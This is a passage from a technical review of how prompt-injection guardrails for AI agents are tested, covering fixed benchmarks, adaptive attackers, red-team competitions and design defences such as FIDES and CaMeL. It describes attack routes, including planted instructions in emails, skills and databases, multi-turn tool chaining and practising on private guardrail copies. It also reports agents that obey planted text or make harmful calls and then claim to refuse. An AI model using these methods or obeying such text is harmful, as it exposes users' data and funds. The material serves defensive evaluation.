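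AgentLAB's attackers adapt to the agent using feedback from its behaviour and from judges within the attack system, but the published method has no step in which they adapt to the guardrail. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the attackers learned which defence was in use or could test new wording against it. The results therefore do not show how well any of the four defences would work against an attacker who studied it.

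The AgentLAB defence results also omit benign utility. In the AgentDojo tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, an injection detector reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 8.0% but also halved benign utility, from 83.0% to 41.5%. AgentLAB's detector may be less disruptive, but attack success rates alone can't show whether it is.

### Three other designs

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents b3, a benchmark developed by researchers from the security company Lakera, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities. It tests an agent's language model at a single step instead of running the whole agent. Each test freezes the agent just before the model responds, inserts an attack into the context, and scores the model's next output. The benchmark has ten of these frozen situations, each at three levels of protection.

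The attacks come from a game in which 947 people tried to break the simulated agents. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful ones against seven models, kept the 210 strongest, and used those to test 34 models, repeating each attack five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant. Models were usually more resistant when allowed to reason before answering, but larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

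Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge two obvious gaps in b3 for a guardrail developer. They tested no external guardrails, although others can add them, and they did not measure utility. They also limited the benchmark to single steps because a model that is weak in one step will probably be weak over several. But a model that does well in one step can still be weak over several, as GPT-5.1's results in AgentLAB show.

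Bazinska and colleagues propose handling longer attacks by splitting them into a chain of snapshots. This works if each step has an output that can be scored as wrong. In the earlier example of the leaked strategy document, though, searching for a file and looking up a contact are both correct responses to the user's requests. The scorer would need information about the later steps to detect the attack.

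Chen and colleagues' platform, which the company Virtue AI released with several universities in May 2026, is much larger. It simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, and has 6,682 tasks, of which 2,806 are benign, 1,998 are attacks through planted content and 1,878 are attacks by a hostile user. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to develop each attack against an agent built on GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks unchanged against eight other combinations of model and agent software.

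Success rates for attacks through planted content ranged from 17.7% for GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw software to 55.7% for Gemini-3-Pro in Google's agent software. For attacks by hostile users, they ranged from 26.9% for Claude Code to 59.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, but their figures support this only for attacks by hostile users. Across both kinds of attack, about 23% succeeded against GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw and about 26% against Claude Code.

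These percentages measure how well attacks that had already worked against GPT-5.1 transfer to other agents. An agent that behaves very differently from GPT-5.1 might look safer partly because nobody developed an attack for it. Almost all the agents refused when asked directly to pursue the malicious goals.

The platform also shows that a benchmark that plants attacks only in emails, files and web pages can miss more effective ones. Attacks in those places succeeded 22.2% of the time against an agent built on GPT-5.4. Attacks hidden in "skills", reusable packages of instructions that people install to extend an agent, succeeded 83.3% of the time. A guardrail that scans only the data returned by tools would not inspect a skill.

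*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers ordinary mistakes. Most of the researchers work at the AI company Vectara. The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, and 182 of them contain some disturbance. Prompt injection is one of five types of disturbance, and the others are error messages, missing data, too much data and several possible matches for a search. The best combination of model and agent software completed 74.8% of the scenarios correctly.

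The team also tested a guardrail that checks each proposed tool call for wrong details, skipped steps and irrelevance. If it finds a problem, the agent can try again twice before the guardrail blocks the call. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrail led the agent to complete 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed and to fail 2 of the 429 it had completed. None of the checks looks for planted instructions, so these results provide evidence about catching an agent's mistakes but little about stopping attacks.

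The low rate of spoiled scenarios may also make the guardrail look better than it is. Naik and colleagues discarded scenarios with several equally good solutions because these made scoring unreliable. Everyday tasks often have several good solutions, and a guardrail may accept one and block the others. The measure also counts only scenarios that end in failure, so it leaves out false alarms from which the agent recovers.

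### Whether the scores carry over to real use

All these environments are imitations. Chen and colleagues copied the names, descriptions and formats of real tools, and argue that results should therefore transfer to the real services. Naik and colleagues ran agents in software that companies already use, but a language model wrote the tool responses. Neither approach reproduces a mailbox with years of contradictory instructions, forwarded messages and private jokes. A guardrail could easily raise more false alarms in such a mailbox than in a simulation.

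Language model judges introduce another source of error. In GuardianAgentBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, judged the results and powered the guardrail. Human annotators reviewed the scenarios, and the judge agreed with people on 56 of 60 sampled cases. If that error rate held throughout, the judge would misjudge about 39 of the 580 scenarios, more than the guardrail's net gain of 28. Many errors may cancel out because the same judge scored the agent with and without the guardrail. But because the judge and the guardrail use the same model, the judge may also accept the guardrail's mistakes as correct.

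Checking the final state of the environment is often more reliable than reading only the agent's final reply. Chen and colleagues found that some agents carried out harmful tool calls and then refused the request. If such a call transferred money, a judge that read only the reply might have recorded a refusal, but a check of the account would show that the money had gone. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* criticises state checks for their all-or-nothing verdicts, under which an agent that collects every confidential file but fails to send the last email may count as completely safe.

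Weak agents can also distort the results. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS-120B completed only 4.2% of benign tasks in customer-management software, and attacks through planted content succeeded 9.3% of the time. That low attack rate is not evidence that the agent is secure, because it could hardly use the software.

The scenarios these benchmarks treat as long are usually fairly short. GuardianAgentBench averages 2.09 turns per scenario, counting tool calls that can run in parallel as one turn. AgentLAB allows 5 to 20 turns, and successful tool-chaining attacks on Qwen-3 took 8.5 on average. Performance can fall quickly even within this range. In GuardianAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on scenarios with one turn and 51.2 on those with seven. These scores measure the agent rather than a guardrail, but the decline is a reason not to assume that results from ten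 turns will hold for a hundred.

Results for single actions don't necessarily hold for whole tasks. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the best guardrail judged individual actions correctly 79.9% of the time. Without the guardrail, the agent completed 62.2% of tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. Adding it reduced unsafe completions only modestly and left the share of safe completions unchanged. The hazards depended on the state of the computer and misled both the guardrail and the agent.

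Developers may also train a model or guardrail on published attacks, either deliberately or because the attacks appear in text collected from the web. A high score could then reflect familiarity with the test. Bazinska and colleagues withheld their strongest attacks, partly to make such training harder and partly to prevent misuse. The withheld attacks averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the public ones, so anyone testing a guardrail on the public set is using much weaker attacks than the researchers did.

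Fixed benchmarks still have advantages that are hard to replace. Because the attacks stay the same, a second team can repeat a test and find mistakes in it, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with AgentDojo. Fixed attacks also allow direct comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in two kinds of agent software and found that attacks by hostile users succeeded 58.8% of the time in one and 38.6% in the other. Benign utility differed by only two points. If each agent had faced different attacks, the gap in attack success would have been much harder to attribute to the software.

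Fixed tests are also easy to repeat. Building the platform took Chen and colleagues about 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model fees, but other developers can reuse the attacks without repeating that work or spending. A full run of b3 requires 3,150 scored outputs per model, few enough to repeat after every major change to a guardrail. A run is most useful when the guardrail fails, because a real attacker could use the same public attack. A pass is weaker evidence because attackers can also try new attacks.

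## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the guardrail

The attacks in a fixed benchmark usually come from people or programs that never encountered the guardrail under test. A good score therefore shows that the guardrail works against attacks that weren't tailored to it. But attackers can also see how a guardrail responds and then try something else. To measure resistance to this, testers use adaptive attackers, which do the same.

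Attacks that worked on one model are much less likely to work on another. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models, saved 62 successful sequences of messages, and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in 11.8% of trials against the other two models in the study. A low success rate for replayed attacks is therefore little evidence of how well a model would resist new ones.

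An earlier government exercise showed how large the difference can be. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of an AgentDojo agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with red teamers (people who attack systems to test them) from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments.

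CAISI's figures measure the agent's own resistance to attack, not a guardrail's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) covers separate defences and reports that adaptive attacks defeated many published protections against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

### What the tester has to specify

The word "adaptive" has two meanings. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, point out that machine-learning researchers tend to use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and security researchers for one who refines an attack by interacting with the target repeatedly. An attacker can be either without being the other, so the label alone is little evidence of how hard a test was. To judge that, a reader needs to know five things:

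- **Knowledge:** what the attacker knows about the guardrail before the first attempt, which can range from nothing to its full source code.
- **Feedback:** what the attacker sees after each attempt, such as the agent's reply, its tool calls, the guardrail's decision or a score.
- **Attack budget:** how many attempts the attacker gets, how many turns each may last, and how much computing or working time is available.
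- **Goal:** what counts as a success and how the tester checks it.
- **Stopping rule:** whether the attack ends at the first success, when the budget runs out or at some other point.

He, Wang and colleagues define their attacker as someone who knows the defence, but the automated attackers in their experiments received no instructions about it and adapted only to the agent's behaviour. The results show how the defence holds up against a persistent attacker, but an attacker who knew the defence might do better.

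Feedback alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker 15 attempts but let only half the attackers see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none.

The attackers in that study also received feedback from the scorer, which a real attacker might not have. Someone who plants text in an email may see nothing unless the attack works. But a guardrail that explains why it blocked an action gives a hostile user more feedback than a bare refusal would.

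The number of attempts does not fully describe an attacker's budget, because the search method also affects the result. He, Wang and colleagues used two automated search programs, allowing up to 250 attempts per task in one and 248 in the other, with the same small language model writing the attacks. Against an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B with no added defence, the first program's attacks succeeded on 50% of the tasks and the second's on 92.5%. A tester who ran only the first program would have greatly underestimated what an attacker could do with 250 attempts.

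The choice of attacking model matters too. In Jain and colleagues' study, the attacker won 14.3% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6 when it was another copy of the same model, and 2.9% when it was GPT-5.4.

Changing the definition of a successful attack can change how the defending models rank. Jain and colleagues' main check looks for specific violations, such as a protected password in a reply. By that measure, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of battles and GPT-5.4 in 9.5%. A broader check, which searches everything the model wrote, including its refusals, gives 15.2% for Claude and 10.8% for GPT-5.4. Some of the additional cases are harmless repetitions of the attacker's text. The main check can also wrongly count a success in a scenario where the attacker tries to get vulnerable code approved, even if the attacker has repaired the code first.

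Jain and colleagues stopped each attack at its first success, as did He, Wang and colleagues. A test that stops there can show that an attacker can break a defence, but not how many different ways there are to do so.

### Plotting success against attempts and turns

Jain and colleagues' main experiment shows how much a single success rate can leave out. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job, such as assessing vendors or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacker controls part of what the model reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. The researchers ran five battles for each attacker-defender pairing in each scenario, 945 in total, and each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. In every round, the attacker submitted new text and then saw the defender's response.

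The table gives the percentage of battles that attackers had won by the end of each round, according to the main check.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

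Attack success rates against the three defenders were 0% to 1% after the first round and 7.9% to 16.8% after 15 rounds, so a test that ended after the first round would have made all three look almost invulnerable. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives 8.3% to 19.0% for the same comparison, but this discrepancy is small compared with the effect of the extra rounds.

Attackers had beaten Claude slightly more often than GPT-5.4 after 10 rounds, but less often after 15. The gap is small enough to be chance, so the results don't support ranking the models, but they do show why a ranking could change with the number of rounds. Against GPT-5.4, attackers won as many battles in rounds 11 to 15 as in rounds 6 to 10, so there is little reason to think that 15 rounds came close to exposing all its weaknesses.

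The rows for low numbers of rounds call for particular caution because Jain and colleagues calculated them by cutting off saved battles early, not by running new battles with a smaller budget. An attacker who knew there would be only one attempt might have opened differently.

Repeating the same attack can help even when the attacker learns nothing, because an agent may respond differently each time. CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have succeeded at least once. The 80% rate suggests that some combinations of attack and task fail almost every time, while others succeed after a few attempts.

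A hostile user who starts a new session after each refusal makes several attempts, while one who leads an agent through a series of innocent-looking requests uses several turns of a single attempt. The rounds in Jain and colleagues' experiment are attempts. The defender gives one response per round and uses no real tools, so the experiment measures persistence across sessions rather than harm that builds up within a run. AgentLAB tests attacks that build up over as many as 20 turns, but its attackers do not adapt to an added guardrail.

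A test of a claim about long-horizon threats should vary both the number of attempts and the turn limit. The tester can plot the attack success rate against the number of attempts, with a separate curve for each turn limit. A reader can then find the attack budget and horizon stated in the coverage claim and check whether the success rate at that point is below the promised maximum. Each attack family needs its own plot, because an average across families can hide one that the guardrail handles poorly.

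### Defenders that forget

In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the defenders start every round with no record of the previous ones. This matches a common situation in which someone closes a conversation, opens another and tries again. It also gives the attacker an advantage, because only the attacker learns from one round to the next.

To measure that advantage, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. They varied whether the defender remembered earlier rounds and, separately, whether the attacker's instructions assumed it did. The table shows the percentage of battles the attacker won, with 54 battles in each cell.

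| Attacker's instructions | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the defender forgets | 57.4 | 31.5 |
| Assume that the defender remembers | 3.7 | 14.8 |

With the first set of instructions, memory cut the attacker's success rate almost in half. But against a defender that remembered, the attacker did better with the wrong assumption than with the right one, so the correct instructions evidently weakened it. If the researchers had reported only the 14.8% figure, readers would have attributed much of it to the defender's memory instead of the attacker's poor instructions.

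These scenarios also produced unusually high success rates, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. In principle, a guardrail could gain the same benefit by keeping a record of blocked attempts across sessions. It would have to link the sessions to the same attacker, who could prevent this by opening another account.

### Why a count of attacks does not measure breadth

Developers often use automated attackers to find weaknesses and then train an agent or guardrail on the successful attacks. Rewordings of one trick all test the same weakness, so a larger collection of attacks does not necessarily offer better protection.

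He, Wang and colleagues investigated this with two automated attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, across 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, rewarding it when it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack not used in training.

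The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful of the three attacks broke 19 of 40 tasks on that copy, compared with 11 of 40 on the other. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team deliberately chose hard cases, using tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model. Each figure counts only the tasks broken by the best single attack, so an attacker who tried all three might have broken more.

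The researchers attribute the gap partly to repetition. Training rewards an attack program whenever an attack works, which reinforces any reliable trick it finds. Training also rewards both programs for variety, but mostly for differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The comparison supports this explanation only weakly. He, Wang and colleagues repeated it with another training method, another model, and both together. Training on PISmith's collection gave worse results in two of these three comparisons, but only by one task out of 40 in one and two in the other. In the third, it did better by one task. The two collections for the other model were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

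Differences in utility also complicate the main result. Before training, the Qwen agent completed 61.9% of its legitimate tasks. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6%, and the copy trained on PISmith's completed 60.8%. Some of the RL-Hammer copy's greater resistance may have come from doing less. Even so, the results show that a larger number of successful attacks does not guarantee better protection.

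### Measuring the variety of attacks

PIPETTE, the system that He, Wang and colleagues built in response, tries to count strategies instead of wordings. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system converts these descriptions into columns of numbers, X, and looks for a small set of strategies, D, that can be combined to reproduce them:

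X ≈ DΓ

Γ records how much each strategy contributes to each attack. The calculation penalises combinations of many strategies, so each attack is described using only a few.

When a new attack arrives, another language model rates how well the known strategies explain it. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, this rating is the explainability score, ES. The attack program then earns a coverage reward, r:

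r = s × (1 − ES)

Here, s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack gets a reward close to 0 if it only rewords a known strategy, because its ES is then close to 1, and a reward close to 1 if it uses a new strategy.

PIPETTE's attack program collected 8,299 successful attacks on the Qwen agent, more than either of the other programs. When a copy of the model was trained on these attacks in the same way, the most successful attack broke 8 of its 40 test tasks. A large collection is therefore not a disadvantage in itself, but its size doesn't show whether the attacks differ in ways that matter.

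The explainability scores fit this account. By the end of the search, RL-Hammer's strategies averaged about 0.20 for how well they explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, while PIPETTE's averaged about 0.60. But all the unfamiliar attacks came from one published method, so the comparison is a limited test of breadth. Help Net Security also notes that the researchers have not checked the scoring model against human judgement.

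Jain and colleagues report that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. However, the three together also fought three times as many battles, and the method removes only exact duplicates. There were no exact duplicates, so the number of distinct inputs equals the number of battles won. If two attackers used the same trick in different words, it was counted twice. The figures show that adding attackers produced more successes, but not that it uncovered more kinds of weakness.

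Attacks can also vary in where they enter. In *PI-Hunter*, He, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for planted instructions already hidden in an agent's environment. It lists the sources the agent can read, such as a mailbox or a set of files, and writes ordinary-looking requests that should lead the agent to each one. If it finds a planted instruction, it temporarily blocks that route to force the search elsewhere.

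He, Miculicich and colleagues report how much of the attack surface, meaning the places where an attack could enter, their system uncovers. Source recall is the share of compromised sources that it finds. Instruction recall is the share of planted instructions that it recovers word for word. A third measure, diversity, shows how evenly the discoveries are spread across N categories:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

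In this formula, pᵢ is the share of discoveries that belong to category i. Suppose there are four categories of source and the system finds 20 compromised items. Diversity is 0 if all 20 are emails, 0.5 if ten are emails and ten are calendar entries, and 1 if there are five from each category.

The researchers compared PI-Hunter with an unrestricted red-teaming agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent under test and the strongest attacks in AgentDojo, PI-Hunter raised source recall from 0.26 to 0.83. Averaged over all the AgentDojo attacks, source diversity rose from 0.11 to 0.84, as the unrestricted agent had found problems mostly in the same kind of place.

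Recall and diversity need to be reported together, because a system that found one planted instruction in each category would score 1 for diversity even if it had missed hundreds. Calculating recall requires knowing the total number of planted instructions. Researchers know this for a benchmark because they planted the instructions themselves, but nobody can calculate recall for a live mailbox.

PI-Hunter's results are also harder to interpret when a guardrail is present. In other AgentDojo tests, with an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, source recall was 0.48 without a guardrail and 0.30 with PIGuard. He, Miculicich and colleagues treat the remaining discoveries as weaknesses that PIGuard missed. But PI-Hunter counts an instruction as found when it can recover the text, whether or not the agent obeys it. A guardrail that lets an agent quote a malicious instruction but prevents the harmful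 action has still worked. PI-Hunter is therefore better at showing which sources a test has reached than at measuring how often attacks succeed.

### Human red teams

Human attackers can pursue ideas that automated attackers never propose. Most automated attackers are language models, and Jain and colleagues note that safety training may make these models refuse to write certain attacks. Testers could then record a guardrail as secure against attacks it never faced.

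One large exercise of this kind was a public competition hosted by Gray Swan, a company that runs contests for red teamers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by researchers at Gray Swan, Meta and other organisations, reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios where agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%.

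Counting the same data by model instead of by attempt gives a success rate of 100%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants broke all 13 models at least once. Neither figure is a good estimate of risk by itself, because the 3.2% includes early experiments and hopeless ideas, and the 100% counts a model that failed once in thousands of attempts the same as one that failed constantly. CAISI adds that the models differed sharply in how many successful attacks people found, and that the more capable models were not consistently safer.

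In the competition, attacks that had beaten the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their replays. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A developer who can keep only a small set of attacks should therefore collect them from the most resistant systems available.

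Prizes influence which attacks people look for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked anonymous agents, received immediate feedback and competed for $171,800 in prizes. Some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, and others rewarded speed or the first success against a target. Rewarding the number of successes encourages participants to repeat a trick that works, the same incentive as in PISmith. A prize for the first use of a new strategy would better encourage breadth.

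Automated attackers are better than people at routine coverage. A person trying to win a prize has little reason to check every folder and calendar, but a program can check them all. When He, Miculicich and colleagues replaced PI-Hunter's separate requests for each source with general ones, source recall fell from 0.48 to 0.19. Programs can also repeat a test under the same conditions after every change to a guardrail. Researchers can also erase a program's history to find out how much it had learned, as Jain and colleagues did, which would be very hard to do with a person.

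The two approaches can be combined. People can look for new strategies, and programs can then try them in every environment and measure how often they work. CAISI's 2025 exercise did part of this. Red teamers wrote attacks for office tasks, and staff ran them in AgentDojo's other environments.

CAISI drew four lessons from that exercise. Testers should keep improving shared benchmarks, adapt attacks to the system under test, report results for each malicious task, and allow repeated attempts. Separate results matter because CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and a single average gave all of them equal weight. These lessons are advice from a technical blog rather than a formal standard, and they set no minimum number of attempts or pass mark.

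### How strong the attacker should be

A developer could object that tests like these are unfair. If 464 people have weeks to work on 13 models, they will probably find something wrong with each, and an attacker with no limits will eventually make every defence look useless. The result would not help customers choose between a good guardrail and a bad one.

The evidence only partly supports this objection, because defences can differ widely under adaptive attack. In another part of their study, Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which 20 teams built defensive software around the same model, gpt-oss-20b. Other teams' attack programs had up to ten rounds to break each defence. Attackers won between 8.5% and 32.2% of their battles, depending on the defence, excluding two entries that often crashed. The typical team's software also gave a helpful answer to 96.6% of ordinary questions at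 the first attempt, although the questions came from a different set of scenarios.

Even a small change to a defence can have a lasting effect on particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In each of the two scenarios that depended on false claims of authority, it fell to zero out of 45 battles. In a scenario about leaking another user's password, it stayed at 18 out of 45. An adaptive test can therefore show which attacks a defence works against, provided the tester reports the scenarios separately.

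Training with PIPETTE's full system cut the share of tasks that the agent built on GPT-OSS-20B lost to the stronger search program from 92.5% to 10%, even though the attacker still had 248 attempts per task. This protection came from changing the agent's model. PIGuard and MELON are instead added around an agent, and He, Wang and colleagues tested them only with fixed attacks, so their study doesn't show how they would compare with PIPETTE against the same search program.

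A better answer to the objection is to match the attack budget to a stated attacker. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page may get many chances, as different agents visit the page, but may see little of what happens inside those agents. An employee with a company account can see every reply, but the company may notice after a dozen blocked requests. If the company locks accounts after five blocks, a test with a five-block limit is reasonable, as long as the attacker can't use another account.

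Limits on live attempts can still give a false sense of security, because an attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. Anyone who can buy or download a guardrail can make thousands of attempts on a private copy, then use only the attack that worked. CAISI's results suggest that such practice helps, since attacks developed on one set of tasks succeeded on others. Jain and colleagues' replays also suggest this, since a saved sequence worked again on the same model about two-thirds of the time. Unless the guardrail is hard to obtain, the budget should include practice attempts as well as those against the real target.

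Developers who choose the attacker also have a conflict of interest, because a weaker attacker makes their product look better. They can reduce this by fixing the attacker's budget before testing and publishing the full curve of success rate against budget, including results beyond the budget they consider realistic. A bank and a small online shop could then use the same test but read the success rate at different budgets.

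## Guarantees that come from design instead of testing

Even a strong adaptive test covers only the attacks that someone tried. Another way to support a coverage claim is to build the system so that certain harmful actions can't happen, whatever the model reads. Programmers dealt with SQL injection, an older problem, in this way. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them as if the programmer had written them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so that the text could never act as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that better detection of malicious input did not solve the problem.

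A language model has no separation between instructions and data, because both reach it as one stream of text. Some developers therefore enforce the separation outside the model, with ordinary code that checks each action. Two prominent examples are Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES.

### Labels and rules in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is untrusted (U) if an outsider could have written the data, and trusted (T) otherwise. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

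When the agent combines data, the result gets a label at least as strict as each source's. Anything derived from a trusted text and an untrusted one is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES can't determine which parts of the input a language model used, so it gives the model's output the combined label of all of that input.

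Before each tool call, code outside the model compares the labels with a policy. The integrity rule applies to consequential calls, such as bank transfers. For a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, it requires:

ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T

Here, ℓ is the integrity label and ⊔ means "combine", so one untrusted ingredient is enough to block the call. The confidentiality rule applies when a call would send data a to a group of recipients R:

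R ⊆ readers(a)

Everyone who would receive the data must already have permission to read it. Developers can adjust the rules for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for an email but allowing untrusted text in its body.

In a simple agent, the first untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted, and the integrity rule would then block every consequential action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and shows the planning model only their names. If a task requires reading the data, a separate "quarantined" model with no tools reads it and puts its answer in another variable. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both use this arrangement, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before any outside data arrives,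 whereas FIDES plans one step at a time.

### What happens to a planted instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails came from an outsider and contains an instruction to forward the user's private mail to an outside address.

1. The user's request enters the planning model's context as trusted text.
2. The planning model calls the email tool. The bodies of the emails come back as untrusted, so FIDES puts them in variables and shows the planning model only the names.
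3. The planning model asks the quarantined model for a summary. The quarantined model reads the planted instruction and may try to obey it, but it can't send email. The worst it can do is write a bad summary, which goes into a new untrusted variable.
4. The planning model proposes sending the contents of that variable to the manager. The choice of tool and the recipient both come from the user's request, so they are trusted. The policy allows untrusted text in the body, and the email goes out.

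FIDES also lets the planning model open a variable and read the emails itself, which makes the model's context untrusted. If the planted instruction then leads the model to propose an email to the outsider, the integrity rule blocks the call however the instruction is worded, because the rule checks only labels. But the same rule would now also block the legitimate email to the manager.

The confidentiality rule would also stop the leak, since the outsider has no permission to read the user's private mail. But the manager may not have permission either. If a colleague wrote only to the user, the rule blocks even the summary that the user asked to send the manager. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can apply only the integrity rule, assuming that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is intentional.

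Other tasks require the planning model to learn something from untrusted data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, so the policy can let the planning model see it. An attacker can still influence the answer by sending a fake meeting request.

### What the proof covers

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This property requires that any sequence of tool calls the agent might make look the same to an outsider when run on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, so no call can copy a secret to a public place.

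The proof does not cover what an outsider could infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent emails an accountant only when a bank balance is low, anyone who sees the email learns something about the balance. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would prevent this, but it would essentially forbid the agent from taking public actions after reading anything secret.

The integrity rule protects against planted instructions. If the labels are right and every call goes through the check, untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action. A coverage claim based on this rule can set the allowed attack success rate at zero and leave the attack budget and horizon unlimited, because the argument does not depend on the number of attempts or steps. No amount of testing could establish that claim. But the argument does not guarantee any minimum level of benign utility, and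 it depends on several assumptions.

These guarantees hold only if both the labels and the policy are correct. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. Text that a user pastes from a web page into a request also becomes trusted. If a developer forgets to list a payment tool as consequential in the policy, the integrity rule won't protect it.

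The system must also check every action and track every flow of data, which security engineers call complete mediation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL. CaMeL can mislabel a variable when a program skips an instruction that would have changed it. It also retries failed plans in a loop outside its label tracking, which an attacker could use to extract a secret one bit at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's use of Python makes its plans hard to analyse in advance. Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language for agents and verified its security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs; CaMeL has no comparable proof.

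Complete mediation can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user wanted the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, but someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider.

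This failure was rare in the team's larger test, a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. That is an excellent test result, but the few successful attacks show that the guarantee for single agents did not extend to the group. When the researchers made agents pass instructions and untrusted data separately, no attack succeeded.

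All of these guarantees apply only when the attack comes from the environment. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted, so its integrity rule does not restrict a malicious authorised user. The guarantee therefore does not cover intent hijacking or tool chaining, the two AgentLAB attack families with a hostile user.

Confidentiality labels can still help against such a user. In the earlier example of a leaked strategy document, the label would stay with the document however many steps the leak took, and the rule would block an email to another company. The rule would block the email even if the companies were partners, until someone changed the label. But if the user typed the document's contents into a new request, FIDES would treat them as public by default.

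### Harm that the rules allow

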